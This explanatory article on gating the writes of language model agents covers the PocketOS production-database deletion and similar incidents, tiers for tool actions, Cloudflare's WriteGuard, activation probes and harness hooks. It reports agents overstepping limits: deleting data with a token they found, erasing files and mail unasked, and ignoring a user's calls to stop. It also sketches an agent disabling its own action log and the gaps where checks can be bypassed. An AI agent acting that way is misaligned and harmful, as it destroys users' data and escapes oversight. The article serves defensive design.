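# Write gates for language model agents: controlling changes to files, records and systems

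## What a write gate is and why agents are given one

A write gate is a check between a language model agent and the things the agent can change, such as files, database records, outgoing messages and running systems. The agent proposes a change, and something other than the agent decides whether it goes ahead. Makers of coding tools and cloud platforms now build such checks, partly in response to cases in which agents destroyed data that nobody had asked them to touch. A case from April 2026 shows what can happen without this check.

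### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

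By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a string that identifies a program to an online service, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway, the cloud provider hosting the database, to delete a volume that held production data. Railway's API did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, and the next morning rental companies had no record of the customers at their counters.

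Reports conflict on what the task was and on how much data was recovered. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither detail is in Crane's post, on which the article relies, so the staging task is better supported. Crane's first post described a restore from the old backup with large gaps, and both Techzine and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported lasting losses on that basis. The better account is a later one by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data again. Crane confirmed the recovery. He and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent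 from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its dashboard. PocketOS and its customers therefore went through a weekend of outage and manual reconstruction, but apparently suffered no permanent loss.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that following its easiest path had produced a token with more access than the work required. He also acknowledged that the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, while the API carried it out immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

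### How an agent comes to change anything

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with particular arguments, such as opening a file or updating a record. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

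Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses, cancel purchases, issue refunds and send email. Looking up an order is a read, because it brings information into the model's context and leaves the shop's records unchanged. The other actions are writes, because each changes some state outside that context. The agent can usually recover from looking up the wrong order by looking again, but if it refunds the wrong customer, the money has already left the shop's account.

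Some harnesses already treat reads and writes differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model handles most approvals instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of tools that skip this check because they cannot modify state, such as file reads and text search. In the PocketOS case, the search for a token consisted of reads, and the request to Railway was the write.

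### Propose, decide, commit

A write gate breaks a write into three steps. First, the agent proposes the write by emitting a tool call, which the harness holds without running. Next, a list of rules, a second model or a person that the agent does not control examines the call and decides whether to allow it. If the call is approved, a program commits the write, which makes the change lasting. In RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, recommended much the same division of labour, in which the agent gathers data and drafts a plan, a person approves it, and a separate program carries it out.

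Without a gate, a change takes effect as soon as the agent requests it. Abdelwahab described Railway's API as working this way, with an operation running once a caller authenticates and requests it. Authentication identifies the caller but does not establish whether the account's owner wants a particular deletion on a particular volume. On 24 April, no component between the model and the storage volume checked whether the owner wanted the deletion.

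PocketOS had rules against destructive actions, but they were in the agent's instructions. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the model quoted one of the rules and listed the ways it had broken them. This "confession", which press reports made much of, is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible account whether or not it matches the process that produced them. It does suggest that the rule was among the model's instructions and failed to prevent the call. The quoted rule was about commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so the model would have had to extend it to a case that whoever wrote it had not included.

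An instruction in a prompt is more text for the model to process. It makes some outputs less likely, which is useful, but the harness will still run whatever tool call the model produces. Crane called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". A builder can test for a gate by supposing that the model ignores the instruction completely. If the write would still go through, there is no gate. Making the instruction more urgent doesn't help much. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her mailbox, and it deleted and archived hundreds of messages while she was telling it to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

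### Four causes of a harmful write

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager action.** The agent has understood the goal and goes further towards it than the user would allow. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a delete for branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local ones.
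- **Honest mistake.** The agent is wrong about what its action will affect. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported such a case from July 2026, on the strength of a developer's Reddit post. Claude Opus 5 ran a command that compares database layouts and needs a disposable "shadow" database to do it. The agent supplied the address of the live database, the tool wiped it as it would any shadow copy, and all 22 tables were reset or lost.
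- **Prompt injection.** Someone has planted instructions in content that the agent reads, and these redirect it from the user's task. Anthropic's illustration is a file telling the agent to post the project's stored settings, which may include passwords, to an outside web address.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, so an example has to be invented: the order-desk agent switches off the log of its own actions so that staff cannot review them.

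A real case can fall under more than one heading. The PocketOS agent was overeager in using a token it had come across. If its later explanation is right, it was also mistaken, because it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

A check on the action can deal with all four because each causes harm in the same way, through a tool call with definite arguments. The gate compares that call with what the user or the policy permits. A request that sends passwords to an unknown address fails the comparison whether the agent was tricked, careless or malicious. The gate therefore doesn't need to identify the cause, which is often difficult. Anthropic notes that overeager behaviour is tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

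The cause of a harmful write still matters to whoever designs the gate. An agent that has made an honest mistake will probably accept a refusal and do something else. An agent that an attacker has hijacked, or that has aims of its own, may disguise the write as something harmless or look for a way around the check, so a gate that handles mistakes well may not stop it. The gate also needs some record of what was permitted, because the same deletion can be routine on one day and disastrous on another.

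Similar incidents continued after April. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the test folder contained links to the live files, and that a cleanup step followed those links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. That story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Another incident has a named witness, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he later recovered through Dropbox.

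These cases establish that agents with write access sometimes destroy things unasked, but it is much harder to say how often. In a study that RIAMO summarised, the security company Cyera went through 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies, 188 in which a company's own agent did harm with no attacker involved, and 65 in which the damage was deleted data. Cyera also estimated that compulsory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. These figures need care because Cyera sells a product for securing agents, as the site that carries its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* shows, and because public reports over-represent dramatic failures. The counts also give no rate, since nobody knows how many agent actions went well over the same period. Attribution is uncertain too. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire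 season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that when the finished edit of a Swedish television series vanished in October 2026, newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system.

### What a gate can decide

A gate that can only allow or block a write will either let too much through or stop too much useful work. Most designs use a subset of five verdicts.

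| Verdict | What happens to the proposed write | On the order desk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The harness runs it at once | The agent adds an internal note to an order |
| Revise | The gate returns it with a reason, and the agent may propose something else | A refund exceeds the price paid, so the agent must correct the sum |
| Hold as a draft | The gate stores it for review, and nothing changes yet | An apology to a customer waits in the outbox |
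| Ask a person | The agent waits until someone approves or declines | A customer wants an expensive order sent to a new address |
| Refuse | The write does not run | The agent tries to erase a customer's purchase history |

Holding a draft and asking a person both involve a human reader, but a draft lets the agent do other work while it waits for review. Railway offers something close to drafts for changes to a project's infrastructure. The platform collects the changes, shows the user a list of differences, and applies them only when the user deploys.

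A gate can also block actions at first and turn to a person if the blocks accumulate. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the harness passes the reason back to the agent and instructs it to find a safer path, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. People who face a stream of harmless requests stop reading them, which is a reason not to send everything to a person from the start, though that would be simpler. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

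### What a gate leaves uncovered

Reads can do harm without changing anything. If the order-desk agent opens the wrong customer's file, that person's address is now in the model's context and may turn up in an answer to someone else. A gate on writes might catch the outgoing message, but it does not control the lookup. Some actions are reads in form only. A web fetch, for example, can send a stolen password to whoever runs the site by including it in the requested address. Anthropic included credentials hidden in web addresses among its test attacks, and Claude Code's automatic mode sends web fetches to the checking model instead of allowing them unchecked as it does file reads.

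The other gap is harm from authorized writes. An unauthorized write is one that the applicable policy or the user's instructions did not permit, whether or not it did damage, so a gate that enforces permission will allow a damaging write if it is permitted. If the shop's policy allows small refunds without question, a fraudster can collect many of them, and the gate will allow each one. People also give bad orders. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer reported in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that they had deleted the wrong volume, which held their production data. A Railway employee answered that the API's delete operation was immediate and permanent. The owner had ordered the deletion, so a permission check alone would have allowed it. The 48-hour delay that Railway added after the PocketOS incident would have left time to cancel it.

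## Sorting an agent's actions by what they can change

The builder of a write gate gives each action a risk tier, which sets how strictly the gate checks that action. If an order desk's gate sent every lookup to a person for approval, customers would wait hours for simple answers, but if it let deletions of customer records through as easily as lookups, it would not protect those records.

### Listing the actions

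The procedure has five steps.

1. List every tool the agent can call, using the harness's configuration and the list that each connected server returns.
2. Find out what the credentials behind each tool permit.
3. Answer the five questions below for the most harmful call the tool would accept.
4. Assign a tier, and split the tool if its calls differ widely in what they can do.
5. Keep unsorted tools switched off, and sort a tool again when its code or its access changes.

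The first step can produce a long list, because agents often get their tools from programs that other people wrote. Many of these programs are MCP servers, which offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried the remote servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, with a median of 11 per server, so connecting five servers could easily add fifty tools. The second step would have mattered at PocketOS, where a token created for managing web domains could also delete storage.

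Tool names are a poor guide to what tools do. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search the code of MCP servers for destructive tools, based on verbs such as "delete" and "send", descriptions and other signs. They defined a tool as destructive if any call to it could permanently erase or overwrite data, send a message, pay someone or run any command the caller chooses. They then listed all the tools in 40 code repositories and found that the program had failed to flag 265 of the 319 destructive ones. It had not found about half of those 265 at all, and had found the rest but not recognised them as destructive.

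People also disagree about borderline tools. Yao and colleagues had two language models label tools independently, and the models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases. Human annotators who checked a sample rejected a few of the "destructive" labels because they considered the action, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. It is therefore worth having two people sort the list separately and discuss the tools they place differently.

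### Five questions that decide the tier

An action that doesn't change state is a read and goes in the lowest tier. Some actions that look like reads do change state. For instance, opening a customer's chat message may mark it as seen, and the customer then expects an answer.

Classifying a write only as reversible or irreversible hides differences in how far it can be undone. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which breaks the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another of their examples, an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, and the withdrawal does not reverse what the supplier did. It is more useful to ask which action would reverse the write, how long that action stays available, and what it would leave behind.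 It also helps to ask what happens if the agent gets no reply and tries again. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but paying a refund twice costs twice as much.

One way to sort an agent's actions is by how many records they change. If reopening one wrongly closed ticket takes a minute, reopening 2,000 would take more than 33 hours.

A write that reaches people outside the organisation usually belongs in a higher tier than one that stays inside, because outsiders may act on a mistake before anyone notices it.

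*Does it alter the agent's own permissions or instructions?* The agent's tool list, stored memory and log settings count here. Changing them may do no immediate harm, but it affects what the agent can do next or what staff can see of its actions. Such a write belongs in the highest tier however the other questions are answered.

No formula combines the first four answers. The tier should depend on the size of the possible loss as well as on whether the write can be reversed, because otherwise every email would go in the top tier. A reasonable rule is to reserve the top tier for writes whose worst result would be both hard to repair and seriously harmful if left unrepaired.

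### Cloudflare's WriteGuard

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sorts its own agents' tools with a system called WriteGuard, which it began offering to customers as a private beta in August 2026. *WriteGuard*, by Cloudflare engineers Roe-Meschke and Johnson, is the main account of the system. It opens with an invented case in which an engineer called Joe has several agents running, and one of them, given too broad a cleanup task, helps close thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Finding the agent responsible takes half an hour. Joe has also been closing tickets by hand, and the ticketing system records every change under his name, so his closures look the same as the agent's.

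WriteGuard has four tiers.

| Tier | Cloudflare's examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Searching issues; viewing a proposed code change |
| Minimal impact | Adding a reaction; marking a notification as read |
| Contained write | Adding a comment; updating a field of an issue |
| Critical | Triggering a production deployment; deleting records in bulk |

InfoQ's *Cloudflare WriteGuard Brings Fine-Grained Security Controls for MCP Servers* (2026) classifies adding a comment as minimal impact, but Cloudflare's own table puts it one tier higher.

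Each tool's configuration specifies its tier, whether it is on or off, and how to label what the agent writes. In the published example, a tool for sending email is a contained write, is switched on, and has its label placed in the message body as plain text or HTML. These settings can be applied without changing the MCP server. Cloudflare wanted to avoid changing servers because its internal portal now connects 27 of them, and building the same controls into each would have taken more work and given inconsistent results. Cloudflare says on its product page that write tools stay off until someone allows them, so a tool added to a server later does not become available to every agent by accident.

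Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe three calls an agent makes to GitLab, a platform where developers store and review code. An engineer first asks the agent to summarise a merge request, which is a proposed code change. Reading the request is in the lowest tier, so WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged. The engineer then asks the agent to comment on the change. Adding a comment is a contained write, so WriteGuard inserts a label naming the agent, runs the tool and records the action. Finally, the agent tries to merge the change without being asked. At Cloudflare, merging typically starts a deployment and must involve a person, so the company has classed the merge tool as critical and switched it off for agents. WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs and records the attempt. Cloudflare notes in a post on MCP traffic that logging after execution can explain a write but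 cannot prevent it.

The labels address the problem with Joe's tickets. An agent at Cloudflare has the permissions of the employee it acts for, and WriteGuard adds the agent's session and the program it runs in to that employee's identity. Colleagues reading a comment can then see that an agent wrote it on Joe's behalf. Cloudflare decided against separate accounts for agents, which would have created a second set of permissions to manage and made it less clear who was responsible.

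WriteGuard also keeps a central audit record of calls that succeeded, failed or were blocked. Each entry lists the server, tool, tier, outcome, user, client program and duration, and omits values that Cloudflare considers secret or sensitive. The system sends these entries separately from the reply to the agent, so logging does not slow the agent down. Cloudflare is still working out what delivery guarantees customers will need for these entries.

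This account of WriteGuard's private beta comes from Cloudflare itself, which has published no outcome data, such as how many harmful writes WriteGuard has stopped or how much legitimate work it has blocked. Its tiers are a useful model, but there is no evidence yet of how much damage they prevent. Other products divide actions differently. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses tiers to decide which calls a second model should examine.

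### The order desk's tiers

The shop's order-desk agent has nine tools, sorted here into Cloudflare's four tiers.

| Action | What decides the tier | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Changes nothing | Read only |
| Add an internal note | One record; staff can delete it | Minimal impact |
| Send an email to a customer | Cannot be recalled, but reaches one person | Contained write |
| Change a delivery address | Reversible until the parcel leaves | Contained write; critical for expensive orders |
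| Cancel an order | Staff can re-enter it while stock lasts | Contained write |
| Issue a refund | Money leaves the shop's account | Contained write up to £50; critical above |
| Close tickets in bulk | Reversible one by one, but may affect hundreds of customers | Critical |
| Delete a customer | Permanent, and removes the order history | Critical |
| Edit the agent's reply guidelines | Changes how the agent handles every later message | Critical |

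Refunds are difficult to sort because the tier depends on the amount. WriteGuard's published configuration gives each tool a single tier, so a shop using it would need one tool for small refunds and another for large ones. Alternatively, the gate could read the amount in each call. Either way, an agent can get around a limit on single refunds by splitting a £400 refund into eight of £50. The gate should therefore add up what each customer has received over, say, 30 days and choose the tier from that total. A second total for the whole shop would help against a fraudster with many accounts. Both totals have to come from the payment records, because a mistaken or manipulated agent may put false information in the call. The £50 limit is a business decision about how much the shop is willing to lose on a bad refund that nobody reviewed.

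If the desk also had a tool for closing one ticket, the agent could call it a thousand times and do the same damage as the bulk tool without making a call in the critical tier. A tier for a small, repeatable write therefore needs a limit on how often the agent can make it.

The internal note ranks lower than comments do in Cloudflare's scheme because only staff see it and it sends no notification. The note tool would belong with the reply guidelines if the agent used old notes as guidance when answering later messages, because a false note could then affect its behaviour for weeks.

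Deleting a customer's record is critical, but the shop can't ban deletions altogether because privacy law may require it to erase someone's data on request. It can disable the deletion tool for the agent, as Cloudflare does with merging, and leave deletions to staff.

### Telling reads from writes automatically

A person can sort nine tools by hand. An agent with hundreds of tools, or with one tool that accepts any database query, needs a program to do at least part of the sorting. Three common sources of information for such a program are declared annotations, HTTP methods and the text of SQL statements.

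MCP lets a server's developer attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that the defaults are deliberately cautious. If the developer omits the hints, a client program should assume that the tool writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside systems.

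The hints can be wrong because they come from whoever wrote the server. A malicious author can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Honest authors also make mistakes, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) deals with tools whose descriptions do not match their code. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A gate can still use an unknown server's hint that a tool is destructive, because acting on it only adds a check, but acting on a read-only hint would remove one.

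Many tools lack these hints. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 tools, 26.0% had no annotation, and only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint; without that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no annotation. Coverage also depends on which servers a researcher picks. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that missing safety annotations were 17.3 percentage points more common in a random draw of servers than in a curated one. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 325 of 1,856 tools used annotations.

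Harnesses mostly ignore the hints that do exist. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits for running agents, and in 39 of them a destructive hint made no difference to an ordinary call. They also paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in this group and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the application did not enforce human approval by default. If every application asked the user before running any tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, but users would see many more prompts. Among tools that the researchers' program flagged but that were not destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

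The method of a request in HTTP, the protocol behind web requests, can also indicate whether an action changes anything. By convention, GET retrieves something, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE may change something. A gateway could let GET requests through and check the rest. However, some developers build services in which a GET request changes data, and many services use POST for harmless searches. In an example published with the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a search for "otters" is sent as a POST request. The tool's name is in a separate header, so a gateway would do better to use that name to look up the tool's tier.

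A gate can use a parser to break a statement in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, into its grammatical parts. It can then allow SELECT, which retrieves rows, and check INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP. Parsing also lets the gate flag a DELETE with no WHERE clause, which applies to every row in the table. Checking only the first word is unsafe, because one string can contain several statements, and the database PostgreSQL accepts a query that deletes rows in its opening clause and ends with a SELECT. Even a full parse can miss a SELECT that calls a stored function that writes data.

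Giving the agent a database account that cannot write is more reliable. GitHub similarly separates reads from writes in its agentic workflows. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, these workflows run the MCP server read-only and send writes through a separate job with its own permissions.

### Why shell commands resist all three

Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer. A single annotation on the shell has to cover both listing a folder and erasing a disk, so it can only describe the worst case. A local command also has no HTTP method to sort it by. Parsing the command doesn't help much, because it reveals which program will start but not what that program will do.

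The form of a shell command reveals little about whether it will change existing files. For *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of language models, Sarfati collected 7,914 shell commands from a coding agent. Of these, 546 had changed or removed a file that existed before the agent started. Python scripts accounted for 90.8% of these overwrites, but only 12.8% of the commands that ran Python overwrote anything. A gate that stopped every Python command would have caught about nine in ten overwrites, but about seven in eight of the commands it stopped would have overwritten nothing. Even a command's full text may not show whether it will change a file. In one episode, the agent ran a script that changed nothing because an earlier part of the same command had switched to the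 wrong folder. The agent then ran essentially the same script from the right folder and changed three files.

The order desk avoids the problem by giving its agent no shell. When an agent's work requires a shell, it is safest to assume that any command may be a write.

### Predicting an overwrite from the model's activations

Sarfati tested whether a monitor could recognise an overwrite before the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had written the command. The monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe read the activations at the marker that opens a tool call, when the model had committed to calling a tool but had not yet written any of the command.

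The agent worked on real bug reports from open-source projects. In 200 episodes it had to fix the bug, and in 100 it could only investigate and write its findings to a new file. After every call, the harness compared the project's files with a snapshot taken at the start, so the labels did not depend on anyone's judgement. In an earlier round, the agent had a separate editing tool and used it for nearly every overwrite, so a scorer that knew only which tool was coming did almost as well as the probe. Sarfati therefore removed the editing tool and paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same kind, such as one Python script with another.

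He trained the probe on eight projects and tested it on four others. On 350 test commands, it reached an AUROC of 0.986. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen overwrite scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless command, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold fixed in advance, the probe caught 93.8% of overwrites and flagged 2.9% of the matched harmless commands. Overwrites made up about 7% of all the commands he collected. If both rates held across all of them, 1,000 commands would produce roughly 65 correct warnings, 27 false alarms and 4 missed overwrites.

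Monitors that read the model's written reasoning did much worse, partly because the model had written none for more than half of the test commands. On the 156 commands with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, scored 0.893 and the probe 0.994. With false alarms held to a usable 1.1%, the probe caught 96.9% of the overwrites and the judge 9.4%. However, the judge was given only the reasoning and a description of the setting, while a gate that examines a proposed write would also have the command. A simple classifier that read the commands scored 0.966 on the full test set, fairly close to the probe, after training on only 738 examples.

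The probe's errors suggest that it detects a planned edit, whether or not the edit succeeds. Most of its false alarms were attempted edits that failed. Most of its misses were indirect edits, such as running a code generator that rewrites files. It also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files that the agent had created, and a builder may or may not want to stop those edits.

Using such a probe in a gate has larger limits. Sarfati studied one model on one kind of task, and the method requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service do not normally give their customers. More importantly, the agent never broke the instruction to leave existing files alone in 2,110 calls, so every overwrite in the test was permitted. Nobody yet knows whether the probe would work as well on forbidden overwrites. Sarfati recommends using it only as an early screen,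 together with a write-protected copy of the project or a file snapshot to catch the overwrites it misses.

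## Placing the gate so that writes cannot go around it

A refund on the order desk passes through several pieces of software before any money moves. The model reads its instructions and produces a tool call, which the harness runs, perhaps through a gateway that other agents share. The tool runs as a process under an operating system, and the payment provider receives a request and pays the customer. A builder could put a check at any of these points. Early checks can use more information about why the agent is requesting the refund, while late checks cover more of the ways a refund can happen.

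| Where the check sits | What it can examine | Who can switch it off | Writes that escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything in the model's context | Nobody needs to, since the model may not follow it | Any write the model proposes anyway |
| Harness's control flow | The stage the conversation seems to have reached | Whoever maintains the harness | Writes made at a stage the program has misjudged |
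| Hook before each tool call | The tool, its arguments and the session so far | Whoever controls the harness's settings | Effects of programs that a permitted call starts |
| Gateway | Calls from every agent to the services behind it | The organisation's administrators | Calls that reach a service by another route |
| Operating system's sandbox | Files, processes and network addresses | Whoever starts the agent, unless administrators forbid it | Harmful edits to permitted files and harmful requests to permitted addresses |
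| Service or database | Every request for its data | The service's owner | Harmful requests from an account that has permission to make them |

### One rule in two places

An instruction in the prompt leaves the decision with the model, so builders often move the rule into the harness's code. One common design is a state machine, a program that divides the work into phases and decides which comes next. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Singapore Management University that put the same rule in two places and compared the results. The experiment shows that a state machine can fail even when the rule is simple.

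They used τ-Knowledge, a benchmark of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, in which a second language model plays the customer. The average task requires 18.6 documents and about ten tool calls. The agent succeeds only if it makes all the required calls and the bank's database ends up exactly as the benchmark specifies. The rule required the agent to verify the customer's identity before making any write, and the researchers counted any write before a successful verification as unauthorized.

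The comparison covers three agents, which all run DeepSeek-v4-Pro and receive the documents for each task without having to search for them.

- **Baseline.** The model had the benchmark's ordinary instructions and all the tools, and chose its own order of work.
- **State machine.** The harness moved the conversation through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation, and offered a limited set of tools in each phase. If the conversation reached execution with the customer still unverified, the harness sent it back to verification.
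- **Tool gate.** This was the baseline with one addition. When the model called a write tool before a successful verification, the harness intercepted the call and returned a request to verify the customer.

| Agent | Tasks | Tasks with an unauthorized write | Unauthorized share of write calls | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
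| State machine | 90 | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Tool gate | 96 | 0% | 0% (0 of 467) | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

The number of tasks varies because technical errors spoiled a few runs. The rates of 4.3% and 4.4% each amount to four tasks, so the state machine did not reduce violations compared with having no gate.

The state machine failed because it checked verification when it chose the next phase, not when the model made a write. The harness worked out the phase from a few recorded facts and could get it wrong. If the model made a write while the phase was set to giving advice or confirming a result, no check applied. The same could happen on the order desk. A customer asks where a parcel is, and the harness sets the phase to enquiry, which needs no verification. The customer then asks for the parcel to go to another address, and the agent changes the address while the harness is still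 in the enquiry phase.

The phases also interfered with legitimate work. The share of writes with the correct arguments fell from 72.2% to 53.3%, and the share of tasks in which the agent failed at least four times in a row with the same tool rose from 1.1% to 6.7%. Lim and colleagues took the repeated failures as a sign that the state machine was hindering the model.

The tool gate's count of zero early writes is not very surprising, because a program that intercepts every such write leaves none to count, provided its list of write tools is complete. Task success did not fall, which is the more useful result. The small rise from 0.462 to 0.490 is within the noise, since each task ran only once and repeating some conditions gave results that differed from the originals by up to about three tasks. The gate more than doubled the cost per task, which the researchers attribute to longer conversations.

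This is good evidence that where a rule is placed matters, but it comes from one model that rarely broke the rule to begin with. The researchers did not test the tool gate on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made an unauthorized write in 41.7% of tasks without any gate. The gate would have had to intervene far more often with that model, which might have lowered task success. The gate also relied on the bank's verification tool, so it could be no stronger than that tool's check of the customer's identity.

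In a wider comparison of five models, Lim and colleagues added about 4,600 tokens of written procedures to the agent's instructions. Haiku's rate of unauthorized writes fell from 41.7% to 15.6% of tasks, but its task success also fell, from 0.250 to 0.156. When the models had to search for their documents, the procedures cut the rate from 12.5% to 1.0% for Haiku and from 14.6% to 3.1% for Qwen3.5-Flash. The procedures made no significant difference in the other seven combinations of model and document access, where the models mostly followed the rule already. Written procedures are therefore worth adding for a model that often skips a step, but Haiku still broke the rule in about one task in six.

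The absolute rates may differ in other settings because they depend on how the simulated customer behaves. Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorized writes in 32.0% of tasks that came with their documents when a weaker model played the customer, compared with 10.4% in the main experiment.

### Rules and hooks in coding agents

The tool gate in the banking experiment ran in the agent's harness, not in the bank's systems. Coding agents let users set up the same kind of check with permission rules and hooks. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call.

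Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks them in that order and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. A team that denies all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore cannot use an allow rule to exempt a harmless one that lists files. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, and the model's instructions cannot change what they allow.

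Hooks can apply conditions that are too complicated for a rule. In one of Anthropic's published examples, the hook's script compares the file path in a proposed edit with a list of protected files, including `.env`, which often holds passwords. If the path matches, the script blocks the edit and sends the model the reason. Hooks can add restrictions but not remove them, because Claude Code applies deny and ask rules even when a hook has approved the call.

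Rules and hooks examine the call, which may show little about its effects. The example script looks for a file path, but a shell command arrives as a single piece of text with no separate path, so the script would miss a command that changed the same file. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match text, so they can miss a command that runs the same program in a different form, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. Claude Code's file rules cover the built-in editing tools and common shell commands, but not a Python script that opens files itself. This gap could be large for an agent that edits files mainly through Python, as Sarfati's did.

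A check in the harness has an advantage over checks further along because it can relate a call to what the agent did earlier. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a "deployment check" value from a file and copies it into a domain's DNS record, which outsiders may be able to read. Both steps are routine, but the value is really a server's password. The DNS service would receive an ordinary update from an authorized account and have no basis for refusing it. AGATE, a gate that runs inside the harness, records where data came from and compares it with what the agent sends out. It also makes the agent less useful, having blocked at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. If a harness lets other programs watch tool calls but not stop them, AGATE can only record what happened.

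A builder also needs to know who can turn these checks off. Anyone who runs Claude Code on their own machine can start it in a mode that skips permission prompts, including those for changes to its project settings folder. Administrators can forbid that mode through managed settings, which users cannot override. Managed settings also protect against extensions called mods. Anthropic notes that on a machine without managed settings or a company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has blocked.

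### What a sandbox adds

An operating system's sandbox limits what a process can do, whichever command started it. Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox on features of macOS and Linux. By default, a shell command can change files only in the current working directory. The same limit applies to every program the command starts, so a Python script that got past a file rule still could not change files elsewhere on the computer. A sandbox like this would probably have prevented the September deletion of live files through links, if those files were outside the working directory.

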